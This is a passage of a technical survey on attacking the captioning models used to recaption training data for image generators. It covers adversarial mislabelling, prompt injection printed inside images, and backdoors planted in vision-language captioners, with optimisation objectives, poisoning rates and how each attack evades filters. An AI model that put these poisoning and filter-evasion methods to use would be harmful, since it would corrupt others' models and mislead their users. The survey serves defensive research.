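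Inconsistent captions can also weaken the defence. If the captioner calls the same logo a star, a badge and a red mark, and misses it half the time, the generator has no consistent term to associate with it. A backpack prompt might then still produce the logo, because half of the captions for poisoned backpack images don't mention it.

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better when it examined several pictures together. Once it had spotted the logo in one picture, it found the logo in others, although it still missed some. They considered this too expensive for large datasets. A cheaper version might use the developer's existing captioner to list every logo, emblem or symbol in each picture. The developer could then count how often similar descriptions recur in otherwise unrelated pictures. For example, the same red star on a backpack, a teapot and a church door would be worth checking.

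## Images that steer what the captioner writes

Nightshade misleads the image generator without changing how the captioner describes the picture. In the reverse attack, called adversarial mislabelling, someone alters a picture so that the captioner describes something else, while the generator still recognises what is there. Replacing every caption does not stop this attack, because the developer's own captioner writes the false caption after the alt-text has been removed. Wu and colleagues tested the whole attack, from the altered picture through the captioner to the trained generator.

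### A statue with a caption about a cat

Suppose an attacker wants a generator to draw statues when users ask for cats. They take a photograph x of a statue and a photograph a of a cat, and look for a small change δ to the statue that solves

minimise distance(φ(x + δ), φ(a)), with no colour value changed by more than ε

where φ is the captioner's image encoder. The problem has the same form as Nightshade's, with the captioner's encoder in place of the generator's. Wu and colleagues usually set ε at 16, on the standard scale of 0 to 255 for the red, green and blue in each pixel.

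A captioner generates text from the encoder's output, not directly from the pixels. If x is a picture of a statue, a is a picture of a cat, and φ(x + δ) is close to φ(a), then the caption g(x + δ) will read much like g(a), perhaps "A grey cat sits on a garden wall." The training set then contains the pair (x + δ, g(x + δ)), a picture of a statue with a caption about a cat, which is the kind of mismatch recaptioning was supposed to remove.

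As with Nightshade, the attack works only if the captioner and the generator encode the altered picture differently. The generator's encoder is usually of a different type from the captioner's and still encodes the picture as a statue. A downstream CLIP model might be less exposed, because many captioners use CLIP-type encoders. If the downstream model also encoded the altered picture as a cat, the caption would match and training on the pair would change the model little. Wu and colleagues tested only generators, so the effect on CLIP models is unknown.

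The changes are small but sometimes visible. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants judged that about 30% of images altered under the same limit of 16 had been tampered with. This visibility doesn't help protect a training set of millions, because nobody inspects it image by image.

### How often the captioner is fooled

Wu and colleagues attacked three captioners with public weights, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, which developers have used to caption training data. They drew images from LAION-Aesthetic and Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of high-quality photographs, and chose 25 pairs of common concepts in each. An altered picture counted as miscaptioned only if the caption named the attacker's concept and not what the picture showed. A CLIP model also had to score the caption as closer to a photograph of the attacker's concept,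 such as a cat, than to the original picture, such as one of a statue.

| Captioner | LAION-Aesthetic, miscaptioned | Photo-Concept-Bucket, miscaptioned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% |

The results vary more between collections than between captioners, even though the captioners differ in design. Wu and colleagues suggest that pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, which often show one object against a plain background, have less detail in which to hide the changes.

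They also measured how well each false caption fitted the cat by dividing its CLIP similarity to the cat photograph by that of the captioner's normal caption for the photograph. A ratio of 1 would mean that the false caption fitted as well as the normal one. Among the pictures that fooled a captioner, the ratio averaged 0.90 to 0.97. The corresponding ratio for the statue averaged only 0.04 to 0.06, so the false captions retained almost nothing of the real subject. The false captions were roughly 120 characters long, about the same as ordinary captions.

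Changing the captioner's prompt did not help. With five prompts, ranging from a request for as few words as possible to a request for the most detailed caption, CogVLM's false captions fitted the attacker's picture about equally well (0.94 to 0.98). One of the five told the model to describe only what it saw, without speculation. The GPIC prompts contain similar instructions. These can discourage guessing, but here the captioner is describing the cat that its encoder's output represents.

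### From false captions to a corrupted generator

For the second stage, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing generators on 12,500 pairs, including 3,125 poisons, the same mix as in their test of ordinary false captions. They again counted a generated picture as a success for the attacker when the CLIP classifier, choosing from 100 common concepts, did not pick the one in the prompt. Each success rate is an average over 25 concepts, with ten pictures per concept.

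With Photo-Concept-Bucket images and CogVLM's captions, the attack succeeded on 95% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% from SDXL and 99% from FLUX, compared with 9% for a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1. The other combinations of captioner and collection gave 88% to 98% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Any wrong picture counted as a success, even a meaningless one. Wu and colleagues observed that the pictures often showed what the attacker wanted, such as sunflowers for the prompt "cow", but did not report how often.

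They also varied the number of poisons for each concept in Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Poisons per concept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

The first 25 poisoned images for a concept have more effect than the next 100 combined. But attacking 25 concepts at once with 25 poisoned images each still takes 625 images, or 5% of the data if the total stayed at 12,500. At 125 images per concept, the share rises to 25%. Few outsiders could reach that share in a web crawl, though someone who supplies a small fine-tuning dataset could.

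The second stage also used only pictures that the captioner had already miscaptioned. This selection makes little practical difference, because pictures that fail receive accurate captions and the attacker can plant more to make up for them. An attacker who needs 125 false captions has to plant about 137 pictures at a miscaptioning rate of 91%, and about 174 at 72%.

The larger uncertainty is whether the attack would work at scale. Wu and colleagues trained one generator from scratch, a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model, on about 500,000 pairs with 500 poisons per concept, and the attack succeeded on 97% of the pictures it generated. Each concept's poisons made up 0.1% of that data, the same share that Shan and colleagues measured for "dog" in all of LAION-Aesthetic. To keep that share among 600 million pairs, an attacker would need 600,000 altered pictures for a single concept. A smaller share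 might be enough, though correctly captioned pictures of cats would still counteract the false captions.

Using altered pictures to make the captioner write false captions was no weaker an attack than supplying false captions directly. When Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on unaltered versions of the same pictures with false captions, 85% of the images it generated were wrong, compared with 95% for the altered pictures. They suspect that the altered pictures produce a larger training error, which changes the model more at each step. On SDXL and FLUX the two methods were within a point of each other, so the captioner's false captions probably work about as well as the attacker's own.

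### Captioners the attacker cannot inspect

In these tests the attacker had the captioner's weights, which is realistic because most documented generators rely on captioners that anyone can download. Private captioners are harder to fool, since pictures made for one captioner misled others less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues then built a version of the attack that needed access only to other public image encoders, not to the captioner itself. It fooled BLIP-3 on 81% of pictures and LLaVA on 73%, but CogVLM on only 19%. They attribute CogVLM's resistance to a newer, differently trained encoder that is less similar to the public ones. An unusual encoder therefore offers some protection, at least until attackers use similar encoders to make their pictures.

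Two commercial captioning services fell in between, with Microsoft's Azure AI miscaptioning 42% of the pictures and Google's Vertex AI 45%. Their captions also matched the attacker's concept less closely, with ratios of 0.67 and 0.58, compared with 0.90 or more for the captioners with public weights. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures the services had miscaptioned, 125 for each of four concepts, using the services' own captions. The attack still succeeded on 82% of generated pictures with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's.

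An attacker can select the successful pictures in the same way, because both services are open to paying customers. Microsoft charged $0.60 per thousand captions and Google $1.50. A provider could look for customers who submit many near-identical pictures, but existing detectors are designed for attacks that make thousands of queries per image, and this one needed about five. Wu and colleagues informed both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

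### Newer models

Wu and colleagues attacked captioners from 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since tried similar attacks on newer models, but they examined only the descriptions these models wrote and did not train any models on them.

The most relevant result for recaptioning concerns Qwen3-VL, the model family that captioned GPIC and supplied captions for i1 and JoyAI-Image. *DarkLLM* (2026) tests an older method, M-Attack, on Qwen3-VL-8B, the version JoyAI-Image used. The attack led the model to write a caption matching the attacker's target for 52% of pictures. The same method succeeded on 66% of pictures with GPT-4.1, 34% with GPT-5-mini and 42% with Gemini 3 Flash.

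Stronger attacks have raised these rates. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, prepared pictures with three public CLIP models and submitted them to ten commercial models. On average, 77.1% of attempts produced a response that matched the scene the attacker had chosen. M-Attack, prepared with the same three CLIP models, averaged 36.2%. The gap was similar for individual models:

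| Model | M-Attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 80.9% |

A model that looks fairly safe under one attack can therefore fail under the next, so a low attack success rate in a published test does not show that a captioner resists attacks in general. More reasoning did not reliably protect the models, and Nie and colleagues found that it could strengthen the attack. In one example from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on an altered picture and treated its centre as uncertain, but still gave an answer close to what the attacker intended. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives further examples from ordinary browser sessions, including a pizza that GPT, Claude and Gemini models all described in terms of elephants. Those cases were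 selected, so they do not show how often such attacks succeed.

These results make it likely that adversarial mislabelling would work on a current pipeline, since altered pictures still mislead captioners and poisoning the generator depends only on the mismatch between picture and caption. The missing step is to use a model such as Qwen3-VL to caption a training set that includes altered pictures, then train a current generator on it.

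### Defences at the captioning step

A developer can alter an image before captioning it, to try to disrupt the attacker's subtle changes, and then pair the caption with the unaltered image for training. Wu and colleagues tested this defence with CogVLM on the four concept pairs for which the attack had succeeded most often. They also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the developer's defences.

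| Treatment before captioning | Miscaptioned, basic attack | Miscaptioned, adapted attack | Poisoning success, basic attack | Poisoning success, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

Compression takes almost no effort and defeats the basic attack completely. Websites often recompress pictures anyway, so some careless attacks would probably fail before reaching the developer. But an attack adapted to compression regained nearly the full effect, and it also did much better than the basic attack against blur and noise, which it wasn't designed to withstand. The version built for unfamiliar captioners was robust without any such adaptation, with 77% of its pictures still miscaptioned after compression, 83% after blur and 70% after noise.

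The developer has a second opportunity after captioning, when it can discard suspicious pairs. Wu and colleagues set four filters so that each would remove 5% of clean pairs. One that looked for poor images removed 6% of the poisons, and one that looked for poor captions removed 1%, no better than discarding pairs at random. These results are unsurprising because the poisoned images look good and their captions are fluent. A filter for pairs that are unusually hard for the generator to learn removed 45%, which would leave about 69 of 125 poisons per concept, more than enough to do damage.

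Using a CLIP model to score how well each caption matched its image worked far better. Discarding the lowest-scoring pairs removed every basic poison. The same filter removed only 6% of the poisons from the adapted attack, because the altered images now fooled the scoring model as well as the captioner. It removed 13% of the poisons made for unfamiliar captioners. A private scoring model should be harder to fool than a public one, but these attacks also worked on commercial captioners, which suggests that keeping the model private would only partly help.

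Diffusion purification, the most thorough treatment in these tests, adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model reconstruct it. It cut miscaptioning by the adapted attack to 1.7%, although that attack was not designed to withstand purification. It also damaged clean pictures. Average CLIP similarity between the original pictures and the captions written from purified copies fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than a quarter of the training set dropped below 0.2, a common cutoff for discarding pairs. A generator trained on the resulting captions drew no birds when asked for two small birds on rocks. Wu and colleagues used a purifier trained on ImageNet with its default settings, so a model suited to web pictures might do less harm.

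Computing time is an obstacle that is harder to overcome. Purifying 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one Nvidia Titan RTX, an older consumer processor. At that speed, a billion pictures would take about 12.5 million hours. Even if an H100 were twenty times as fast, purification would take roughly forty times as long as captioning the same pictures at the rate Chandrasegaran and colleagues achieved.

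Using several captioners might also correct for the mistakes of any one. For SANA, Nvidia's developers captioned each picture with more than one VLM, then picked a caption at random, favouring those with higher CLIP scores. Wu and colleagues tested this method with three captioners. When the choice was as random as the method allowed, 38% of the adapted attack's pictures received a false caption, and 60% of generated pictures came out wrong. When the pipeline always took the highest-scoring caption, those figures rose to 99% and 84%, because the attacker had already made the false caption look like the best match.

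A stricter rule would keep a picture only if all the captioners named the same main subject. The work on adversarial mislabelling does not test this rule, but existing results suggest an upper limit on the attack's success. An attack cannot fool all three captioners more often than it fools the most resistant one, and the version built for unfamiliar captioners fooled CogVLM only 19% of the time. The developer would have to generate three captions per picture and would lose unaltered pictures whose captions differ, such as those of rare animals. Captioners with closely related encoders would add little protection.

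Altered images could also come from artists who want to deter developers from training on their work, rather than plant a particular association. Wu and colleagues have released code for their attack and plan a separate tool, Hemlock, for these artists. If Hemlock becomes as popular as Nightshade, web crawls could pick up many altered images. Developers could then train a detector on Hemlock's output, just as LightShed was trained on Nightshade's.

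### Captions in the attacker's own words

The adversarial mislabelling that Wu and colleagues tested uses the caption of another picture, so the attacker can plant only what a picture can show. Other attacks don't have this limit. In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made four models with public weights respond with a sentence chosen in advance, whatever the picture showed. They combined ten pictures, ten sentences and five prompts, and used a language model to check the responses. Depending on the prompt, the attack succeeded on 83% to 100% of attempts with LLaVA, 85% to 91% with Qwen2-VL, and 78% to 96% with Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL.

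Replacing all alt-text with synthetic captions stops an attacker from using alt-text to plant a false claim about a company or a meaningless trigger such as "zx". An attacker who can make images that dictate the captioner's output can plant both again, but this requires the captioner's weights. The dictated caption would normally be unrelated to the image, so checking captions against images should catch the crude cases.

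Image attacks work less well on commercial models, but they can still steer the captions of some. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, combined barely visible lettering with small pixel changes, within the same limit of 16. They asked four models to caption 100 pictures and had a language model rate how close each caption came to the attacker's sentence. They counted a similarity above 0.3 as a success, which gave success rates of 74% for GPT-4o, 53% for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 2.5 and 7% for Claude 4.5. The threshold is lenient. Average similarity was only 0.34 for GPT-4o, so many of the successes were loose matches, and an attacker who needs an exact trigger phrase would succeed less often than these rates suggest.

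A subtler attack leaves the description accurate and adds to it. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) altered pictures so that models answered questions about them correctly but with a slant, an advertisement or a link. Across three models with public weights, the advertisement appeared in 33% to 51% of answers and the link in 22% to 31%. Another model judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the picture. Captions altered this way would be hard to filter, because most of the text would match the image.

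The method has practical drawbacks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues allowed pixel values to change by up to 32, twice the usual limit, and each image took 1 to 3.5 hours to prepare. The attack had little effect when they tested its transfer to GPT-4o with positive, negative and neutral slants, and the models they attacked directly are now old.

Small visible patches can also control a captioner. *CaptionFool* (2026) tested a captioning model that divided each picture into 577 squares. Altering 7 of them, about 1.2% of the picture's area, was enough to steer the caption to chosen words. The alterations worked on 50 COCO photographs that had not been used to make them.

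If an attacker put such a patch on 300 unrelated photographs and the captioner wrote "banana" for all of them, the patch backdoor could survive replacement of every caption. Nobody seems to have trained a model on such captions. The attacker would probably need to redesign the patch for each captioner, and a developer might disable it by compressing or cropping the pictures first.

### Words that the captioner copies

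An attacker can steer the caption without optimisation by printing words in the picture. Some captioners are designed to copy this text into the caption, including Z-Image's and, under the long prompt, GPIC's.

If an attacker prints the trigger "zx" on pictures of boats, a captioner that transcribes visible text might write "A white sailing boat in a harbour, with the letters 'zx' on the hull." This accurate caption would put the trigger back in the training text. In a dataset like GPIC, where only 9% of pictures receive the long prompt, about 27 of 300 planted boat pictures would have captions containing the trigger.

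This would probably make a weaker backdoor than false alt-text. The letters are in the picture as well as the caption, so the model can connect "zx" with the lettering instead of the boat. A later search ending in "zx" might then favour pictures with those letters on them. The outcome depends on which connection the model learns more easily, and researchers have not yet measured it.

A captioner may also mistake a printed word for a fact about the scene. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, traces this problem to work from 2021 in which a misleading label caused CLIP to misclassify an object. Researchers later found the same problem in models that generate text, including when the images were photographs of physical labels. If a dog wears a sign that reads "banana", the captioner should mention both the dog and the sign, because a caption that mentions only a banana would make the pair another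 mismatched-caption poison.

The usual CLIP filter might make this worse, because it could read the sign, score the picture as a good match for a caption about bananas, and keep it. Some developers, including Tencent, extract printed text with a separate model, and they could use its output to blank out the words before captioning or scoring. This would also remove information from the many harmless pictures of shopfronts, book covers and road signs.

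### Instructions printed in the picture

An attacker can also print an instruction in the image for the captioner to ignore the picture. Older models were safe from this because they read text poorly. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried printed text on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the models failed to recognise even black words on a white background. Developers have since trained captioners to read well, which improves the lettering in generated images but also makes this attack possible.

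Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, printed instructions on COCO photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo. An attack succeeded if the model gave the instructed output instead of describing the photograph. With bright purple text in the centre, twelve wordings succeeded on 73% to 100% of attempts. When the researchers coloured the text to blend into the background, the highest success rate was 64%.

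Font size strongly affected success. In a test of five small sizes, the smallest never succeeded in 800 attempts, while the largest succeeded in 38% of attempts. Developers usually shrink images before captioning them, which should help by making small lettering harder to read, but it would do nothing about large lettering.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a captioner, because GPT-4-turbo received the picture without a written request, whereas a captioner also receives the developer's prompt. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models 21 pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to answer in French or in German, with one instruction as text and the other as an image. Each model almost always followed an instruction in an image when it was given alone. When given both, the models followed the text between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and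 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the image.

The preference for text does not reliably protect every model. In another test, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues turned documents with hidden instructions into images and asked models questions about them. An attack succeeded if the model tried to carry out an action that only the hidden instruction requested. None of the standard attacks worked on GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, but 59% worked on Qwen3.6-plus and 55% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With attacks adapted to the defence, the worst-case success rates for GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose to 17.8% and 10.7%.

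These tests also don't show exactly how a captioner would behave, because a request to describe a picture does not clearly forbid obeying the words in it. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, the model that captioned GPIC, but prompted the models to follow the instructions in the image. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) reports that this work linked success to font size and visual degradation. A more useful test for recaptioning would be to print instructions on a few thousand photographs and caption them with the GPIC prompts.

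The preference for text may be useful to developers who want the captioner to read alt-text as well as the picture. They could supply the alt-text as an image of words, which would make the captioner less likely to obey an instruction hidden in it. Fine-tuning the captioner to act on the text it reads could weaken this protection, because Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on harmless instructions presented as images made them more willing to follow instructions in that form.

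## Captioning models that are themselves poisoned

A backdoored captioner describes most pictures accurately but produces the attacker's text whenever the trigger appears, even in pictures the attacker has never seen. The fault is in the model's weights, so it remains until the developer repairs or replaces the captioner. In an adversarial-mislabelling attack, the fault is in the pictures. An altered picture of a statue can make an unpoisoned captioner write about a cat, but the captioner still describes unaltered pictures correctly, so discarding the altered ones ends the attack.

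### How a backdoor gets into a captioner

Captioners also learn from image-caption pairs, so an attacker can poison them much as they can a downstream model. Many captioners, including the one Li and colleagues built, contain a CLIP image encoder, which is trained on scraped pairs. If someone planted Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor in the encoder, it would map a patched photograph to a vector close to "banana" before the language model received it. Developers often freeze the encoder while they train the rest of the captioner, so later training on clean pictures would probably not remove the backdoor. This is an inference from the design of captioners, because the experiments below all poisoned models during fine-tuning.

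Fine-tuning sets are an easier target because they can be very small. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a public set of 3,500 detailed image descriptions, in which 35 planted pairs would make up 1%. Such sets are usually of higher quality than a web crawl, so a caption that doesn't match its image would stand out. *Shadowcast* argues that an attacker therefore needs text that fits the picture. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository and knows nothing about the models that others will train on it.

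An attacker can also publish a captioner after controlling all of its training, and the model will appear to work normally to the people who download it. Many projects use captioners from the Qwen-VL family, so a backdoor in one of these models could reach many datasets. None of the research described here found a backdoor in a released captioner; the researchers planted the ones they studied.

A new captioner can inherit faults from an old one. Developers often train captioners on synthetic captions, and if the old captioner writes "dog" for every cat, each picture of a cat gets the wrong caption in the new captioner's training set. A patch backdoor would probably not spread this way, because ordinary training pictures don't contain the patch, so the old captioner describes them correctly. The attacker would have to plant patched pictures in the new set as well.

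### Patches and physical objects

Several VLM backdoors published in 2024 used the same method as the attacks on CLIP, adding a small pattern to the image and changing its caption. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, also list BadVLMDriver, a 2024 attack that used physical triggers instead of edited pixels.

These attacks differ in how much of the true caption they keep. In *SRD*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared BadNet, an attack originally designed for image classifiers, with TrojVLM, which adds a training term to keep the text natural. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human-written captions, both put the attacker's word into more than 99% of captions for pictures with the trigger. The CIDEr score measures agreement with the human captions based on shared phrases. For BadNet, it fell from 101.2 on ordinary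 pictures to 1.3 on triggered ones, so almost nothing of the true description remained. For TrojVLM, it fell only from 105.7 to 82.9. A filter that compares captions with pictures should therefore catch BadNet's output much more easily than TrojVLM's.

### Shadowcast

Shadowcast, also from 2024, needs no trigger. It makes a VLM misdescribe ordinary pictures of a chosen subject, for example by identifying Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attacker collects photographs of Biden, has a VLM caption them, and has a language model reword the captions to name him clearly. The attacker then alters each photograph almost invisibly, as in Nightshade and adversarial mislabelling, so that the VLM's image encoder produces nearly the same output for it as for a photograph of Trump. No colour value changes by more than 8. A person who checks the pair sees Biden with a caption about Biden, but the VLM's language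 model receives vectors that resemble those of a Trump photograph and learns to produce Biden's name from them.

Xu, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on a dataset that included these pairs. They counted an answer as a success if it named the attacker's subject and not the real one. With 30 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded on more than 60% of new pictures. With 50, it succeeded on over 95% of Trump photographs, and on over 80% of pictures in a second task, which aimed to make the model mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light. The researchers asked direct questions such as "Who is this person?" and got similar results with other wordings. However, a captioner that describes a whole scene may not name anyone.

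The same method can plant an opinion. The researchers altered pictures of nutritious meals to resemble junk food in the encoder's output, then paired them with text about protein and vitamins. After training on these pairs, the model described junk food as healthy. In another task, the goal was to make the model present video games as good for physical health. That result is harder to interpret because a model trained on clean data already did so for about half of the test pictures.

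Shadowcast also worked, though less well, when the attacker prepared the pictures with a different VLM. It remained effective in three of the four tasks when the training pictures were JPEG-compressed.

### Everyday concepts as triggers

Shen and colleagues used things that already appear in photographs, such as dogs, beaches and snow, as triggers. A small classifier first scores how strongly each training picture shows the chosen concept. The attacker picks a threshold, inserts a phrase into the captions of all pictures above it, and leaves the rest alone. The training loss is then

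L = (loss on clean pairs) + γ × (loss on poisoned pairs)

where γ sets how much the poisoned pairs count.

When 1% of pairs were poisoned with the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection", a LLaVA model trained on COCO produced that phrase for every test picture above the threshold, and a BLIP-2 model did so for 96.2% of them. The success rate also depended on the concept. On Flickr8k, a smaller collection, the attack on BLIP-2 succeeded on all pictures above the threshold for "yellow" but on only 35.7% of those for "curved". Some of these rates are based on few pictures, because only those above the threshold count. Shen and colleagues give 30 out of 1,000 as an example. The backdoor also made ordinary captions somewhat worse. LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO fell from 137.8 to 118.0.

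The attacker normally has to control training. On Flickr8k, the LLaVA model never produced the phrase when γ was 1. The success rate rose to 33% with γ at 10, 67% at 100 and 100% at 1,000. Someone who only plants pairs in another developer's dataset can't set γ, so for LLaVA this method suits an attacker who publishes weights. BLIP-2 was easier to attack, and the researchers used a γ of 10 for it.

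A second method suppresses a concept instead of adding a phrase to it. Shen and colleagues wanted the captioner to stop writing "cat" without training the backdoor on any captions about cats. They added a temporary branch to the model that expresses its internal state as a list of concept strengths and predicts words from that list. They found the 20 concepts that most increased the probability of "cat", then trained the model to minimise

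L = (distance from the same state with those 20 concepts set to zero) + λ₁ × (difference between the branch's output and the normal output) + λ₂ × (error on ordinary captions)

The middle term transfers the change to the model's normal output, so the attacker can then remove the branch and publish the model with its architecture unchanged.

To measure success, the researchers took pictures for which a clean model wrote "cat" and counted how often the altered model did not. The rate was 98.9% when the model was trained on COCO, 70.5% with Flickr30k and 34.1% with Flickr8k. They report that most of the errors named something else, such as a dog, rather than using a synonym or omitting the cat. However, the model still had some knowledge of cats, because the researchers did not remove cat pictures from the data used to train the branch in the first stage. They also list side effects on other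 words as a limitation, since these would make the attack easier to notice.

### Backdoors that leave every caption alone

CBV, presented in 2026, plants a trigger in a VLM by changing only the pictures in its fine-tuning set. Guo and colleagues first compute a faint pattern of noise that disrupts the match between image and text in a public CLIP model. This pattern is the trigger. They then take an ordinary training picture and have a diffusion model redraw its most important region. At each step of the redrawing, the update is

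guided update = ordinary update + λ₁ × (pull toward a picture with the trigger) + λ₂ × (pull toward that picture's text)

The redrawn picture looks natural and keeps its original caption, but it contains features of the triggered picture. In the main test, the attack aimed to make the trained model write "dog" when a triggered picture showed a person. Presumably the attack works because the model learns to link the trigger's features with the words of an accurate caption about dogs.

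When 5% of the training pictures were poisoned, the attacker's word appeared in 84% to 88% of captions for triggered pictures across four models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Five older methods that keep captions accurate, designed for picture or video classifiers, reached at most 15%. Guo and colleagues suggest that imitating a single class label doesn't add enough detail to the picture to change a whole description. With 2% poisoned, CBV's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 60%.

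A 5% poisoning rate would be only 175 pictures in the small set that Xu, Yao and colleagues used, but 50,000 in a set of a million. An attacker could supply that many only by publishing much of the dataset. Guo and colleagues did not use the absolute number of poisons to predict how the attack would work at other scales.

The two papers on accurate-caption attacks also define "clean-label" differently. Xu, Yao and colleagues apply the term to Shadowcast because its text fits the visible picture, while Guo and colleagues call Shadowcast "dirty-label" because the attacker writes that text. CBV works on pairs whose captions the attacker can't change. For recaptioning, whether the text fits the picture matters most, since the captioner replaces the text no matter who wrote it.

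### Target captions chosen after training

In a normal backdoor attack, the attacker must choose the target caption before training. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*. They pasted a small picture into the corner of a larger one and replaced the caption with a description of the small picture. After training on many different examples, the model learned to describe whatever picture appeared in the corner and ignore the rest.

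Once someone has trained a model on these pairs, the attacker can choose a caption z, find or generate a small picture t(z) that shows it, and paste that into any photograph. To hide the small picture, the attacker can replace it with faint noise δ that has a similar effect on a public image encoder Φ:

minimise the average over photographs x of distance(Φ(x with δ), Φ(x with t(z) pasted in)), with δ kept below a limit

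Lin and colleagues tested small pictures that had not been used in the poisoning. They counted a caption as a success if its similarity to the target, measured with a sentence-comparison model, was at least 0.6.

| Model | Visible small picture | Faint noise, limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 81.7% | 82.3% |

These figures are for photographs from Flickr8k. In the same test, two fixed-target attacks almost always succeeded on targets they had been trained for but never on new ones. To simulate a real attack, Lin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate a small picture for each of 200 captions, then turned the pictures into noise triggers. These triggers succeeded 83.7% of the time.

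The attacker still can't make the captioner write any text they like, because the method needs a picture that shows the target. They could use a brand's logo as the target, but not a false claim about the company that makes the product. The concept triggers of Shen and colleagues have the opposite limits, since the attacker must fix the phrase before training but can choose any text. When the phrase was a web address, it appeared in 50% to 100% of BLIP-2's captions for five trigger concepts.

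### If the captioner's own training data had been recaptioned

Before fine-tuning a captioner, a developer could use a second captioner to recaption the training set. The outcomes in the table are all predictions based on how the attacks work, because none of the papers tested this defence. They rest on the assumption that the second captioner is sound.

| Attack on the captioner | What the attacker supplies | Likely result after recaptioning |
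|---|---|---|
| Patch with a changed caption | Pictures and captions | Fails |
| Shadowcast | Pictures and fitting captions | Depends on the encoders and the wording |
| Concept trigger with a phrase | Changed captions and, for LLaVA, a changed loss | Fails if the attacker only supplies data |
| Suppressed concept | A changed training procedure | Survives |
| CBV | Pictures only | Probably survives |
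| Target chosen after training | Pictures and captions | Partly survives |

The captioner that is supposed to clean the data may also misread Shadowcast's altered pictures. This would help if it shares an encoder with the new captioner being trained. It would describe the altered Biden photograph as Trump, and the new captioner would learn the correct name for what its encoder detects. A cleaning captioner with a different encoder would probably recognise Biden and, if it names people at all, restore the poisoned caption.

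Recaptioning should weaken the version of the attack that plants opinions. Xu, Yao and colleagues added the rewording step because a plain caption for a nutritious meal might list the food without calling it healthy, which can make the poison much weaker. A captioner told to describe only what is visible would write that kind of plain caption.

CBV doesn't depend on false text, and an accurate new caption would again name the visible subject. The main uncertainty is whether the features hidden in the picture would also affect the older captioner. They might, because they were computed with a CLIP model and many captioners use CLIP-type encoders.

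Corner pictures are a harder case. When Lin and colleagues gave a clean model photographs with a small, visible picture in the corner, 43.3% of its captions matched the small picture's description. Recaptioning might therefore leave almost half of the poisoned pairs with roughly the caption the attacker wanted. A captioner that described both pictures would do less harm, because the new model would not learn to ignore the main one. The noise triggers hardly affected the clean model (1.7%), but the attacker uses them only after training.

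Cleaning the training data would not remove the suppression of "cat", because the suppression comes from the training procedure. A developer who downloads finished weights also has no training data to clean.

### From the captioner to the training set

A captioner backdoored with a patch trigger does no harm to a dataset until patched pictures enter it. If the attacker plants 300 patched photographs and the captioner writes "banana" for all of them, recaptioning restores the link between patch and word that it was meant to break, and the downstream model could learn the captioner's backdoor. The attacker has to poison the captioner as well as the crawl, but doesn't have to optimise each planted picture individually.

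When the trigger is an everyday concept, other people supply the pictures. Most concepts in the 600 million pairs of LAION-Aesthetic appear with less than 0.04% of the images. If a captioner misdescribed every picture of a concept at that limit, it would write

0.0004 × 600,000,000 = 240,000

false captions, without the attacker planting a single picture. This figure is arithmetic, not the result of an experiment. It is also an upper estimate for the phrase attack of Shen and colleagues, in which only strong examples of the concept set off the backdoor. If a tenth of the pictures passed the threshold, there would be 24,000 captions with the phrase.

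Unlike ordinary poisoning, the backdoor also removes accurate captions. An attacker who plants 1,000 mismatched pairs for the same concept leaves about 240,000 accurate ones, so only 0.4% of the pairs are false. If a captioner suppressed the concept as reliably as the COCO model suppressed "cat", about 237,000 captions would be false, outnumbering the accurate ones by about ninety to one. The concept sparsity that Shan and colleagues described would then no longer matter much.

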